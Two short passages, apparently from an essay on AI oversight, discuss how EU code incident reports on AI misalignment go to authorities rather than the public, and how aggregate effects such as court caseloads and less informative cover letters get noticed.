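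Outsiders will find it hard to make up for this. TNW reports that companies following the EU code send their incident reports to the authorities, not the public, and that the code's categories do not clearly cover misalignment that causes neither measurable harm nor a security incident. A researcher looking for a pattern across companies would have to rely on what each company chose to disclose, such as OpenAI's six reports.

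People are most likely to notice aggregate effects when the institution that receives the work already keeps records of it. The German social courts could report their growing caseload because courts record every case they open. Employers have no shared record of how much they can still learn from a cover letter, so it took economists with access to one website's data to measure how much less informative the letters had become.
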